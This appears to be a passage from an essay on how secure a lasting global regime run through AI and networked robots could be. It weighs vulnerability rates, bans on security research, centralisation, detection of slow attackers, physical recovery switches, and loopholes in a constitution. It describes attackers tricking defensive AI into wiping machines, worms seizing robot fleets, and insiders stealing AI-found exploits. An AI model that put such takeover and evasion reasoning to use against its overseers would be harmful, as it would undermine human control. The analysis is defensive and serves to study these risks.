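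Any regime that keeps changing its software also creates new flaws. Ozment and Schechter found up to 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines of new or altered code in OpenBSD. That is a low estimate, because it leaves out vulnerabilities nobody had found yet. Even if AI wrote code with a thousandth as many vulnerabilities per line, a regime that added a billion lines a year would still create about 33 vulnerabilities a year.

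The hazard is therefore most likely to fall towards zero in a simple core that never changes, such as the machines that check signatures, and least likely to in the AI that deals with people. A regime could try to design the core so that corrupting the AI wouldn't let anyone take over the core, but it would still rely on the AI for judgements the core can't make.

### How a monopoly on power changes the race

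A dominant institution could make attackers much weaker than today's hackers. It could ration powerful computers, close independent laboratories and keep anyone from getting a copy of its software to study. It would also find more flaws than a few hidden rebels could, because it would have a whole planet's resources.

Such control would have to be very strict, because attacks can be cheap. Healey reports that Mythos produced eight working exploits from known vulnerabilities within hours, for well under $20,000. Some attacks need even less. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE using a theorem from 1997, and a surveillance system might not recognise that kind of work in a notebook. Rebels who needed a large computer might take over one of the regime's.

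Banning security research would also hurt the regime, because flaws would go unreported and unfixed. Academics and volunteers made and published every practical break in the earlier table except the break of Enigma, so everyone else could stop using the broken schemes. Lohn counts the large number of defenders as an advantage because a flaw that one of them finds can be fixed everywhere.

Suppose a ban worked so well that rebels found a serious flaw only once in a thousand years, and each flaw they found had a one in a hundred chance of bringing down the regime. Over a million years they would find a thousand flaws, and the regime's chance of surviving them all would be about one in 23,000. Slowing the attackers' search is therefore not enough if the defenders never remove any flaws.

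The regime could have its own AI do the research in secret, which would keep shrinking the pool of flaws as long as the AI reported what it found. But the research would also produce dangerous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding software vulnerabilities may help malicious actors as well as defenders, and that how to tip the balance towards safety remains an open question. An insider who stole the results would have everything needed for a coup, unless the regime had already fixed every flaw the AI had found.

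Central control makes each mistake more serious. In January 2003 SQL Slammer, a worm that copied itself from machine to machine, used a shared flaw to infect nearly every vulnerable computer on the internet in less than ten minutes. Healey, who worked at an investment bank at the time, recalls that the bank disconnected from the internet for a week while it fixed its machines. A regime whose robots all ran the same program and were controlled through one network might lose them all within ten minutes.

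This kind of attack made Finnveden and colleagues uncertain about cybersecurity. If hackers paralysed a country today, its neighbours could provide clean computers and expert help, but a global regime would have no neighbours.

Centralisation has advantages too. Lohn suggests that a network with a few central hubs would have more single points of failure but would also let defenders concentrate on those hubs. Healey thinks AI defences may work best when centralised, because they can learn from more data. A regime could share information about attacks centrally while giving each region different software and its own commander. AI makes it cheaper to produce different software for each region. Separate commanders could refuse orders from a hacked centre, but they could also refuse legitimate orders.

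### Breach and overthrow

Most breaches would not end the regime. To overthrow it, an attacker would have to spread control from the first machine to enough others before anyone could respond, and then stop the regime from restoring what it had lost.

Suppose a breach occurs every ten years, one in a thousand breaches spreads widely before anyone notices, and the regime fails to recover from one in a thousand of those. Each breach then has a one-in-a-million chance of being fatal, which gives the 90% chance of survival calculated earlier. Making recovery fail a tenth as often would help as much as preventing nine out of ten breaches, and may be easier because the regime can rehearse recovery as often as it likes.

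Detection works best against slow attackers. If a saboteur must seize 200 bases one at a time, with a 5% chance of discovery at each, the chance of finishing undetected is about one in 28,000. A worm that reached all 200 within minutes would give the defenders almost no time to notice. The regime should therefore slow attackers down. Lohn mentions delaying suspicious actions until a person approves them. A regime could also install updates in one region months before the next, and keep some forces off the network.

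Recovery needs something the attacker can't reach. Each robot could carry its start-up program in memory that nobody can alter without opening the case, so that a physical switch would restore the robot. Guards who took no orders over the network could operate those switches. The regime would also have to fix the original flaw before reconnecting anything, or the worm would reinfect the robots.

A powerful means of recovery is itself a target. Lohn warns that attackers might trick defensive AI into doing damage for them, since it can shut down programs and wipe machines. If an alarm could make the regime reset half its army, rebels would only need to fake one. Whoever controls the resets could also use them to install a different ruler's software, so the regime would have to divide that power among several holders and deal with the difficulties of replacing them.

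An overthrow might not require a breach. Schneier expects AI to become as good at finding loopholes in tax codes and regulations as it is at finding flaws in software, and notes that governments usually take years to close a loophole. A constitution meant to last a million years could have loopholes too, and they would be hard to close because its founders would have made it hard to amend. If someone found a lawful route to power that the founders hadn't foreseen, such as a gap in the procedure for filling vacancies, the machines would obey the new ruler.
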